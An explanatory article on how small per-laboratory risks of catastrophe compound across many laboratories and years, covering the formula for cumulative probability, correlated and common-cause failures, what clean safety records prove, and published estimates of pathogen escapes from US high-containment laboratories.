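# How small risks of catastrophe add up across many laboratories

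## What does it mean for a small risk to compound?

A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of letting it escape into the surrounding community. On its own, that laboratory looks safe, with about a 0.5% chance of an escape over fifty years. A hundred equally safe laboratories working for the same fifty years have a 39% chance of at least one escape between them. The combined risk is higher because there are many more opportunities for an escape, even though each laboratory is as careful as before, and a single escape may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

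Three fields of research raise this problem in earnest. Some biologists study potential pandemic pathogens, and some deliberately create them. These are microbes that are likely to be virulent and to spread easily among people, few of whom are immune. High-energy physicists collide particles at ever higher energies, and a few critics have asked whether a collision could produce something that destroys the Earth. AI developers are working towards self-improving AI, a system that does a substantial part of the work of making its successor more capable, and the fear is that people could lose control of the result.

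The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple. It doesn't come from any of these fields, and real escape rates are disputed.

### The formula

The per-lab risk, p, is the probability that one laboratory causes a specified event in one year. In the running example, that event is an escape. Without a specified event, a figure such as "a risk of 1 in 10,000" is meaningless. One laboratory working for one year makes one laboratory-year, so ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, as does one laboratory working for a century. Each laboratory-year is a trial. If p is 1 in 10,000, each trial is like one throw of a 10,000-sided die with one bad face.

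Two totals matter, and people often mix them up. The cumulative probability, E, is the probability that the event happens at least once over all the laboratories and years counted. The expected number of events is the sum of the individual probabilities. For 5,000 laboratory-years at 1 in 10,000 each, it is 0.5, which means that if history could run many times over, there would be an average of one escape for every two runs. At 20,000 laboratory-years the expected number is 2, which is impossible for a probability, so the two totals can't always be equal.

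One could find E by adding the chance of exactly one escape to the chance of exactly two, exactly three and so on. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, give the simpler route, which is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one. It goes like this:

- The chance that one laboratory gets through one year without an escape is 1 − p, here 0.9999.
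- To get through two years, it must be lucky in the first and lucky again in the second. The chance of both is (1 − p) × (1 − p), or 0.9998 to four places.
- Every further laboratory-year multiplies by 1 − p once more. With n laboratories and y years there are ny of them, so the chance of no escape at all is (1 − p)^(ny).
- Either there is no escape or there is at least one, so the two chances sum to one.

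Hence:

E = 1 − (1 − p)^(ny)

For one laboratory over 50 years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999^50, or 0.5%. For 100 laboratories over the same period, it is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or 39%. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that an escape at one laboratory doesn't change the chance of an escape at another. Some real experiments meet this condition better than others.

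Nothing requires the laboratories to be alike. If trial number i has its own risk p_i, then the chance of no event is the product of all the separate terms (1 − p_i), and

E = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3) … and so on to the last trial.

*Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) gives the example of a production line whose four steps have error risks of 5%, 2%, zero and 1%. Adding these gives 8%, while the exact chance of at least one error is 7.8%. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two steps go wrong. Such cases are very rare when all the risks are small, and Juslin and colleagues find that adding and multiplying give virtually the same answer until the total reaches about 20%.

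The sum is therefore an upper limit on E. For equal laboratories it is npy, which is also the expected number of events. This limit holds even when the events are not independent, so it is the safest of the formulas for a rough estimate.

A closer approximation comes from the fact that 1 − p is almost equal to exp(−p) when p is small, where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Multiply ny such terms together and the exponents add up:

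E ≈ 1 − exp(−npy)

At 5,000 laboratory-years, the approximation differs from the exact answer only in the fifth decimal place. If the risks are unequal, the sum of all the p_i replaces npy. As long as each risk is small, the cumulative probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of events. For example, a hundred laboratories at 1 in 10,000 are together as dangerous as ten at 1 in 1,000.

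| Laboratory-years at p = 1 in 10,000 | Expected number of escapes (upper limit on E) | Cumulative probability of an escape, E |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

Cumulative risk rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off as it approaches one, because each new laboratory-year can add to E only in histories where no escape has happened yet. In the example, the first 1,000 laboratory-years add 9.5 percentage points to E and the tenth 1,000 add fewer than four. Compound interest on savings instead starts slowly and speeds up, because each year's interest is a percentage of a larger sum. The chance of having had no escape does behave like compound interest, but at a negative rate, since it shrinks by the same small fraction with each laboratory-year.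 For the low totals that laboratories and regulators usually discuss, twice the laboratory-years means about twice the risk.

### How long until it happens?

If each laboratory has a small yearly risk p of an event, the chance of at least one event within 1/p laboratory-years is about 63%. Setting ny = 1/p in the formula gives the chance of no event as (1 − p)^(1/p), which is very close to 1/e, or 37%, for any small p. People often restate a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as a "once in 10,000 years" event, which can be misread as meaning that 10,000 years will pass without one.

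This point came up in a 2015 dispute over influenza research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who studied how flu viruses pass between ferrets, had put the yearly risk of a laboratory-acquired infection (one that a worker catches from the material handled there) at 1 in 10 million per person. Ten people had access to his laboratory, so he put the risk at 1 in a million per laboratory-year and derived a waiting time of a million years. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz objected that the million years could mean the time to a 10%, 50% or 80% chance of an infection. Putting Fouchier's numbers into the formula for E gives 0.63, so a million years is the time to a 63% chance of at least one infection.

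Klotz saw little to learn from that result, but 1/p has a standard meaning as the average wait for an event. A few very long waits pull that average above the typical wait, so the chance of an event passes 50% well before 1/p years. If p is constant, a quiet spell doesn't change the risk. A laboratory that has gone 9,999 years without an event faces the same 1 in 10,000 risk in the next year as it did in the first.

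A more useful question fixes the cumulative probability in advance and asks how many laboratory-years it takes to get there. Solving the formula for ny gives

ny = ln(1 − E) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − E) / p

where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 1 in 10,000, a 10% chance of an escape takes about 1,050 laboratory-years, an even chance about 6,930 and a 90% chance about 23,000. A single laboratory would need more than a millennium to reach even the first of these. A hundred laboratories reach it in ten and a half years, and reach even odds in 69. The time to a 100% chance is infinite, as Klotz also points out, since there is always some possibility that the luck holds.

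### When the number of laboratories grows

So far n has stayed fixed. Research fields that succeed tend to attract newcomers, and then the laboratory-years have to be added up over a changing number of laboratories. If there are n_0 laboratories at the start and their number grows continuously at a rate g, the total after y years is

laboratory-years = n_0 × (exp(gy) − 1) / g

Ten laboratories operating for 50 years make 500 laboratory-years. If the risk of an escape is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the cumulative probability is about 5%. If the number of laboratories instead grows continuously at 7% a year, it reaches about 330 by the end, and the total of about 4,590 laboratory-years raises the cumulative probability to 37%. If new laboratories open only at the turn of each year, the total is about 4,070 and the probability 33%. With either kind of growth, more than half of the laboratory-years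 fall in the last decade. A field can therefore go decades without an escape while it is small and still have most of its risk ahead of it.

Growth has an even stronger effect on waiting times. With ten laboratories, it takes almost 700 years to reach an even chance of an escape if their number stays the same, but only 56 if it grows by 7% a year. To keep the field's yearly risk constant at that growth rate, every laboratory would have to halve its own risk about once a decade. The savings-account comparison fits only here, although it is the number of laboratories that compounds.

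### How people judge cumulative risk

Hardly anyone works out E correctly unaided. McCloy and colleagues review a 1997 study by Doyle, who told people the yearly chance that a natural hazard would hit their house, such as 0.5%, and asked for the chance of at least one hit over periods of up to 50 years. None of the participants used the correct method. About one in six failed to see that the chance must rise with time, and more than one in four did when the risk was contraceptive failure. The most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which led some people to answers above 100%.

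Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is a less serious mistake than it sounds. For a 0.5% yearly risk over 50 years, it gives 25%, where the right answer is 22%. Someone who multiplies has understood that small risks add up, and errs on the side of caution. The more damaging mistake, which people also make, is to give an answer close to the risk of a single trial. Juslin and colleagues had 40 students in Uppsala combine four percentages, described to half of them as risks on a production line and to the other half as quantities in a blood test. Before training, the students' answers to the "at least one" questions were too low, near the average of the four figures when the right answer was near their sum. After 60 practice items with feedback, the answers became accurate, though many students seem to have reached them by adding the figures and subtracting something from the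 sum.

So people err in both directions. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, website visitors who guessed their chance of exposure at events of different sizes were on average only about 2.5 points too low, but that average combined large overestimates with slightly more numerous underestimates. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, cite similar evidence of one group that severely underestimates cumulative risks and another that slightly overestimates them. They add that the correct total can seem so implausible that people distrust the data behind it, a problem that better arithmetic would not fix.

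A fairly simple remedy is to ask people, at each stage, about those still unharmed. McCloy and colleagues had 37 people in Dublin work through such problems one year at a time, and gave some of them questions of this kind (of the 700 who stayed healthy in the first year, how many stay healthy in the second?). This group answered 22 of 24 items correctly on average, compared with about 15 for the rest. Whether the problem used percentages or counts of people made no reliable difference. The sample is small, but the helpful questions follow the same steps as the derivation of E, which suggests that most people can understand the idea once somebody lays it out in order.

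Choosing what to do about several risks at once seems to be harder. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) ran experiments in which 2,072 participants divided an imaginary budget among three independent threats to humanity's survival. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the three separate chances. If the chances of surviving two of the threats are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25 instead of 2. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. It is doubtful how far this carries over to laboratories. When every risk is around 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is almost equal to the sum of the separate risks, and the sensible policy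 is to spend where a given amount of money removes the most risk.

### Infection, escape, pandemic, extinction

The same arithmetic applies to any event, so it is easy to enter the probability of one event and mistake the result for the probability of another. Writers on pathogen research often confuse four events.

A laboratory-acquired infection may go no further than the worker who catches it. An escape happens when the pathogen gets from the laboratory into the surrounding community, whether through an infected worker or another route such as contaminated waste. An escape becomes a pandemic only if the pathogen then spreads from person to person around the world, and many escapes would die out first. A pandemic would cause extinction only if nobody survived it.

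Each of these has its own p, and each p is the one before it multiplied by the chance of taking the next step. Suppose that one escape in ten starts a pandemic. A per-lab risk of escape of 1 in 10,000 then becomes a per-lab risk of pandemic of 1 in 100,000, and over 5,000 laboratory-years the cumulative probability falls from 39% for an escape to 4.9% for a pandemic. (Taking a tenth of 39% would give 3.9%, which is too low, because some histories contain two or more escapes and each of them has its own chance of starting a pandemic.)

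Klotz's letter gives a clear example of such a chain, but it uses one number for two different risks. It introduces Fouchier's 1 in a million as the yearly risk of an infection in the laboratory, then enters it into the formula as the risk of an infection that reaches the community. The second risk ought to be smaller if some infected workers never pass the virus on. At 1 in a million per laboratory per year, thirty laboratories have a 0.03% chance of at least one escape over ten years. If an escape has a 10% chance of leading to a pandemic, the probability of a pandemic is 3 in 100,000. Klotz then supposes that the pandemic infects a fifth of a world population of 7 billion and kills a tenth of those infected, or 140 million people. Multiplying those deaths by the probability of a pandemic gives an expected toll of 4,200.

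Those 140 million would be 2% of humanity. That would be among the worst catastrophes in history but far short of extinction, and the further step to extinction can't be estimated from records of past outbreaks. By contrast, the accident that the collider's critics fear would cause extinction at once, with no lesser events whose frequency anyone could count.

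## What has to be true of the experiments for their risks to add up?

The formula for cumulative probability multiplies the chances that each trial passes without the event. It doesn't require the trials to be independent, as long as each p_i is the risk on that trial given that nothing has gone wrong so far. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an essay that applies the statistics of lifespans to the human species, uses the standard name for this risk, the hazard. The simpler version of the formula, with the same p for every trial, is right only if the hazard stays the same after many trials without the event, and often it changes.

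Changes in the hazard can affect E only if they happen before the first event. If an escape at one laboratory leads the others to buy better filters, later escapes become rarer, but the chance of a first escape is the same as before.

### One unknown fact behind every trial

An experiment might have a 0.1% risk of disaster per trial because of something that can go wrong independently each time, such as a torn glove. A thousand trials would then have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

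The same 0.1% could also come from a shared unknown, which is an unknown fact that is the same for every trial. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the experiment is dangerous, in which case every trial carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 99% chance that it carries no risk. The risk on the first trial is again 0.1%, but the cumulative probability can never exceed 1%, even after a million trials, because there is only a 1% chance that the experiment is dangerous at all.

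| Trials | E if each trial has its own 0.1% risk | E if there is a 1% chance that every trial carries 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 9.5% | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | just under 1% |

The right-hand column levels off because each clean trial is evidence that the experiment is safe. After ten clean trials, the chance that the experiment is dangerous has dropped from 1% to 0.35%, and the risk on the next trial has dropped from 0.1% to 0.035%. After fifty, the risk on the next trial is about 1 in 190,000.

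A figure of 0.1% doesn't by itself show which column applies. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), a paper on predicting collisions in orbit, distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from random variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge. It adds that the two are easy to confuse because both kinds of probability obey the same mathematics. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that a modeller who has mislabelled it may not notice the dependence.

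The general result behind the table is Jensen's inequality. For a known p, the chance of no event in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Plotted against p, this is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out, so that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Mathematicians call such a curve convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point. Hence

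average of (1 − p)^N ≥ (1 − average p)^N

and uncertainty about a shared p can only lower E, or leave it alone when there is a single trial. Two trials are enough to see it. If p is 10% for certain, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If p is equally likely to be zero or 20%, the chance is half of 1 − 0.8², or 18%.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to a forecaster who puts the chance of nuclear war at 5% a year. If that rate is fixed, like the bias of a coin, the chance of a century without war is 0.6%. If the forecaster is unsure of the rate and lowers the estimate as peaceful years go by, the chance is 17%. The post uses 5% to make the gap conspicuous. With inputs it describes as more realistic, the same change lowers the probability of war within a century from 76% to 57%. That is a large drop, but war is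 still more likely than not, because the forecaster in the model, though unsure how high the rate is, never seriously considers that it might be zero. A commenter does consider that possibility, and concludes that the total risk can't exceed the probability that the world is vulnerable at all.

Real experiments usually mix the two kinds of risk. The 4.9% chance of a pandemic over 5,000 laboratory-years in the running example assumes that each escape has its own 10% chance of taking hold, depending on whom the first patient meets. If instead all the laboratories hold the same virus, and the 10% is the chance that this virus can spread among people at all, the probability of a pandemic is a tenth of the 39% chance of an escape, or 3.9%. The gap widens with repetition, and at 50,000 laboratory-years the probability is 39% under the first assumption and 9.9% under the second.

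A safety argument is the theory, model and calculation meant to show that an experiment cannot cause a catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses hidden flaws in such arguments. The argument can itself be a shared unknown, because a hidden flaw in it would affect every trial that relies on it.

### Known differences between laboratories

Differences between laboratories push E in the other direction, raising it very slightly. If several positive numbers have a fixed average, their product is largest when they are all equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). The chance of no event is such a product, with one factor of 1 − p_i for each laboratory. Making the risks unequal without changing their average therefore lowers the chance of no event and raises E.

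If two laboratories each have a 10% risk, the chance of at least one event is 19%. If one is safe and the other has a 20% risk, the chance is 20%. So an average risk of 10% per trial can produce a total risk over two trials of 18% if the trials share an unknown risk, 19% if they have the same known risk, or 20% if they have different known risks.

*The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) sets out the more general theorem, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved. For a given expected number of events, the actual number varies most when the risks are equal. Unequal risks keep it closer to the average and make it slightly less likely that no event occurs.

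At realistic levels of risk, the effect is negligible. If ten of the hundred laboratories carried all the risk, at 1 in 1,000 a year each, the cumulative probability over fifty years would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point. An analyst who knows the average risk can therefore ignore how that risk is spread across laboratories when calculating E, but a regulator deciding which laboratories to inspect can't.

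How much uncertainty lowers the total depends on whether it is about something the laboratories have in common. For example, each of the hundred laboratories might have a 10% chance of being badly run, with a yearly escape risk of 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance of being faultless. If each laboratory's quality is independent of the others', the uncertainties average out, and E over fifty years is 38.7%, barely below the 39.3% for laboratories known to have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If all of them instead rely on one containment method, with a 10% chance of a flaw that gives every laboratory a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance of no flaw, E is 9.9%.

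### Failures with a common cause

Several laboratories can also fail at once because of a single fault, called a common cause. A manufacturer might ship a bad batch of filters, or a storm might cut the power to every laboratory in a city. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes this "objective" dependence between events from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between estimates of their probabilities. A power cut would link the laboratories' failures even if everyone knew their probabilities exactly.

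For two laboratories, A and B, the chance of at least one escape is

E = p_A + p_B − (chance that both escape)

A common cause raises the chance that both escape, so it lowers E, the chance of at least one escape. The expected number of escapes is still p_A + p_B, because averages add whether or not the escapes are independent. Escapes therefore happen on fewer occasions, but are more likely to happen together.

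The table below shows the effect for the hundred laboratories over fifty years. Each laboratory's yearly escape risk is 1 in 10,000 throughout, and the common cause, when it occurs, leads to an escape at all hundred.

| Share of each laboratory's risk due to the common cause | Expected number of escapes | Chance of at least one | Chance of 100 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 39% | practically zero |
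| Half | 0.5 | 22% | 0.25% |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Whether the bottom row is better than the top one depends on the event. For a terminal disaster, one that ends human life or the possibility of recovery, only E matters. Once one failure has caused such a disaster, the other ninety-nine that happen with it add no harm, so the bottom row is far safer. For a disaster that can happen again, the expected harm depends on the expected number of events, which is the same in all three rows. A hundred simultaneous outbreaks could well do more than a hundred times the damage of one, since they would compete for the same hospitals and vaccines.

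The experiment with the shared unknown has the same property. The expected number of disasters after 1,000 trials is one in both versions, because there is a 1% chance that the experiment is dangerous, and if it is, there would be about a hundred disasters. This assumes that everyone continues even after a disaster. If the first disaster reveals the danger and the work stops, the expected number drops to about 0.01, and E is again the number that matters.

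A fault shared between laboratories lowers E for a given p, but a fault shared between the barriers inside one laboratory raises p. Containment is layered, so an escape may require two barriers to fail together. If each barrier fails independently on 1 occasion in 100, both fail on 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each barrier's failures instead come from a power cut that disables both, both fail on about 1 in 900, which makes p about eleven times higher.

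Common-cause failures are hard to estimate because most recorded failures involve one component. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) suggests adjusting estimates more slowly after single-component failures than after failures of several components. In its example, analysts halve their upper estimate for multi-component failures only after seeing ten single-component failures, but they halve their lower estimate for single-component failures after seeing one multi-component failure.

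### Risks that fall and risks that don't

A hazard can also fall because people get better at the work. E can't exceed the sum of the hazards, so if the yearly risks over all future years have a finite sum, E never rises above that sum. If the sum is infinite, the event is certain to happen eventually.

A field with a yearly escape risk of 0.1%, halving every ten years, is of the bounded kind. If the decline is continuous, the sum over all future time is the starting risk multiplied by the halving time and divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

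0.1% × 10 / 0.693 = 1.44%

If the risk instead drops once a year, the yearly risks add up to 1.5%. If it stayed at 0.1% a year, the field's cumulative risk would pass 1.5% in about fifteen years and keep rising towards 100%.

The 0.1% has to be the risk of the whole field. If the number of laboratories doubles every decade, the same improvement at each of them only keeps the field's risk constant, and the sum of the risks over time grows without limit.

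A finite sum of yearly risks doesn't guarantee safety, and even when the sum is infinite, the probability of a catastrophe can stay low for a very long time. If each year's risk is 0.1% divided by the number of the year (0.1%, then 0.05%, then 0.033%), the sum is infinite, yet the cumulative probability takes about a million years to reach 1.4%. If the 0.1% is instead divided by the square root of the number of the year, the cumulative probability is 1.8% after a century and 86% after a million years. For practical decisions, it is better to fix a period and add up the risks within it.

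*Survivorship curves and existential risk* also argues that reducing an ongoing danger early does more good than making the same reduction later, because it applies to more years. The essay distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid impacts, which last until someone removes them, from transition risks, which a species faces once as it passes from one condition to another. A transition risk lowers the chance of survival only during that passage, so it doesn't build up over the years.

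A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, another forum essay, attributes the hopeful result of one model of economic growth to the assumptions that safety research cuts risk exponentially and that it does so quickly. A field that wants to rely on these assumptions to predict a decline as fast as a halving every decade needs evidence from its own research.

The Space Shuttle is a discouraging precedent. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a NASA study that used 30 years of flights to reconstruct the danger at different dates, found that the risk moved in steps instead of falling smoothly. It could also rise when the programme gave up safety margin for performance. According to a news story on collectSPACE, a spaceflight site, a NASA safety study put the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen,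 the last of which was the Challenger disaster of January 1986. Managers at the time had believed in 1 in 100,000 and engineers in something closer to 1 in 100. (The Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, gives NASA's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000, which was hardly nearer the mark.)

Nobody would survive a terminal disaster to investigate it, so safety against one can improve only through theory, testing and precursor events, which are failures that did limited harm but share causes with a possible catastrophe. Without lessons from these sources, the risk may stay constant, and complacency, ageing equipment or pressure for results may raise it. An initial risk of 0.1% a year adds up over fifty years to a 1.4% chance of catastrophe if it halves every decade, 4.9% if it stays constant and 19% if it grows by 5% a year.

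### What a clean record proves

Before the Challenger disaster, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. According to the reconstructed figures, the chance of this was about 7%, so NASA had been lucky. Twenty-four successful flights were too few to rule out luck.

The rule of three makes this exact. If an event hasn't happened in N independent trials, then p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To derive it, look for the p that would make such a clean record a 5% fluke:

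(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so Np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

After 24 flights without a loss, the upper limit on the Shuttle's risk per flight was about 3/24, or 1 in 8 (1 in 8.5 without the approximation), because any higher risk would have produced at least one loss more than 95% of the time. The record was therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 10. Supporting the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss.

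Laboratories face the same difficulty. Showing from the record alone that a laboratory's annual risk of an escape is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 laboratory-years without an escape, or three centuries for a hundred laboratories. If the risk really is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting that far without an escape is only 5%. A field therefore can't prove this level of safety from experience without first taking most of the risk it wanted to rule out.

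Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no trial has detected, and they know its conditions well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* includes questions about how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If laboratories notice only half of their escapes, 5,000 laboratory-years without a noticed escape count as 2,500. The rule also gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that using the rule to assign frequencies can make some side effects that the trials never observed look more common than they are.

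Correlation also weakens the record as evidence. A hundred laboratories that repeat one procedure under the same conditions may supply much less evidence than a hundred independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for software and finds that a long record with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with no failures. An unbroken run of successes could be the result of strong correlation between the tests, and a few failures are evidence against that.

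Estimating the probability of an event on the next trial, rather than only a limit on it, requires a prior, which is a view held before the trials about how likely each value of p is. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. After S events in N trials, it gives the next trial a probability of (S + 1)/(N + 2), as if there had been one extra event and one extra non-event. With no events, this is 1/(N + 2), so after 5,000 laboratory-years without an escape, the risk of one in the next laboratory-year is 1 in 5,002. The chance of at least one escape over the next 5,000 laboratory-years is almost exactly one half.

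The answer depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a seismologist and her assistant in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The seismologist counts the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet. Her assistant counts each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade more finely brings the result down towards 1/2. Without realizing it, the two are using different priors. Before seeing any data, the seismologist gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and her assistant gave it only 1/11. If no event has occurred for a period T, Sevilla and Erdil recommend putting the chance of a further quiet period t at 1/(1 + t/T), which is the same in any unit of time.

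That repair doesn't fix a larger fault, which is that the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening on the first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the Gherkin, a London skyscraper. When the building was finished in 2003, the rule would have given it an even chance of collapsing within a year, and 19 years later it still gave 1 in 21. The rule ignores the fact that engineers design buildings to stay up. The post proposes using 1/(N + M + 2) instead, with M large enough to make the first-trial figure sensible.

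Changing the prior considerably changes the estimated risk for the laboratories, even though their record is the same. If engineering studies supported an initial risk of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, M is 9,998, and after 5,000 laboratory-years without an escape the risk is 1 in 15,000, a third of Laplace's figure. The chance of an escape over the next 5,000 laboratory-years is then 25% instead of 50%.

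Neither version allows for an event that is impossible, so neither puts an upper limit on E. Engineers who assess safety-critical software often want to allow for this, and they have developed a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that doesn't require a full prior. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, an assessor may be able to justify only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the least favourable one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing initial confidence that a system is free of faults on the fraction of similar systems, judged faultless by similar means, that proved faultless after long use.

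Operating without an escape then strengthens that confidence, but it is much better evidence against large dangers than against small ones. The containment method described earlier has a 10% chance of having a flaw. If the flaw would cause an escape once in 1,000 laboratory-years, then 5,000 laboratory-years without an escape reduce the chance that it exists to less than 0.1%. If it would cause one only once in 100,000 laboratory-years, the same record reduces the chance only from 10% to 9.6%. Small dangers can therefore remain almost as likely after long experience, and these are the ones that add up over many laboratories.

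This favours starting small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' scheme for self-driving cars, in which the first deployment is limited and each stage of safe operation supports the next. A large hidden danger then has few chances to do harm before it is discovered. Staging helps much less where the first failure would be terminal. Even a clean record is harder to interpret in that case, because nobody would be left to observe a failure.

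### A checklist for any field

1. Which event is the figure about, and could it happen twice? For a repeatable disaster, look at the expected number of events as well as E. For a terminal one, look at E.
2. If one trial turned out to be dangerous, would the others be dangerous for the same reason? The more the answer is yes, the less repetition adds, and the chance that the danger exists at all is a ceiling on E.
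3. Could one fault strike many laboratories at once, or several barriers in one laboratory?
4. Is the yearly risk of the whole field falling, after allowing for newcomers? Add it up over the period that matters, and ask what evidence there is for the decline.
5. How many trials have passed without the event, and would anyone have noticed it? Divide three by the number of independent trials. If the claimed risk is far below the result, the support for it has to come from somewhere other than the record.

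## How often do pathogens escape, and what does that imply worldwide?

Work with dangerous pathogens meets the conditions of the formula for E better than most research does. An accident in one laboratory, such as a needle slip, does not affect the chance of an accident in another, so most of the danger is chance risk, which is independent in each laboratory-year. Finding p is hard because every estimate starts from accident reports written for other purposes, and the number of laboratories is partly a guess.

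Most estimates of how often pathogens escape are based on workers who leave the building infected. A researcher might catch a pathogen by pricking a finger or breathing in droplets from a spill. If the infection is noticed and reported, doctors can treat or isolate the researcher, and the pathogen probably spreads no further. Otherwise, the researcher carries it out of the building at the end of the working day. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) therefore treats each undetected or unreported infection as an escape, whether or not anyone else catches it. Such infections are easy to miss because high-containment laboratories don't normally test healthy staff, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). "Undetected" has to mean undetected at the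 time, because an infection that nobody ever discovers can't be counted.

Pathogens also escape in other ways. Smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, in 1978, and it is still uncertain how the virus reached her from the laboratory on the floor below. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus infected British farms, very probably after leaking from old pipes between two laboratories. Laboratories can also ship live pathogens that they believe are dead. Klotz (2019) recounts in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* how a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

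No agency seems to routinely collect data on that last kind of failure, but US laboratories have to report infections with certain pathogens. The usable data therefore cover escapes through infected workers, and a rate based on them leaves out escapes by any other route.

### Four infections in seven years

In the United States, institutions must register with the government before handling select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. They must also report any theft, loss or release of these agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed the reports from 2004 to 2010, and Klotz and Sylvester took two numbers from that review.

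The first is four undetected or unreported infections, all in laboratories at biosafety level 3. (Biosafety levels, or BSLs, grade containment from 1, the lowest, to 4.) The second is an average of 292 registered laboratories in each of the seven years. Hence

laboratory-years = 292 × 7 = 2,044

p = 4 / 2,044 = 0.00196, or about 0.2% a year

The paper also gives the denominator once as 2,004, which is a misprint. The result is about twenty times the running example's 1 in 10,000, and about 2,000 times Fouchier's figure for the Rotterdam laboratory.

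Four escapes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the same kind of reasoning as the rule of three, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, that range implies a 5% to 39% chance of at least one escape.

The numerator is also weak because none of the four escapes behind the 0.2% involved a virus, let alone one that could start a pandemic. The CDC's review found 11 laboratory-acquired infections in all, and CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) attributes ten to bacteria and one to a fungus. None was fatal, and none spread to another person.

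Klotz defends the substitution by arguing that human error hardly depends on the pathogen or the biosafety level. By Klotz's count, human error caused 79% of 749 incidents reported to the select-agent programme and 67% of 128 reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). This is a fair argument about how often people make mistakes, but a weaker one about how often they then fall ill, which also depends on how few particles can infect someone and whether they travel through the air.

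There is very little direct evidence on influenza. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among workers who may have come into contact with a type of flu that caused a pandemic in 1957. But the group was small, and the study describes the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown.

The denominator has two faults, which bias the rate in opposite directions. First, as Klotz and Sylvester point out, the 292 include laboratories at BSL-2 and BSL-4, although all four infections happened at BSL-3. They asked the CDC for the number of BSL-3 laboratories but didn't get it. With the smaller, correct denominator, the rate would be higher.

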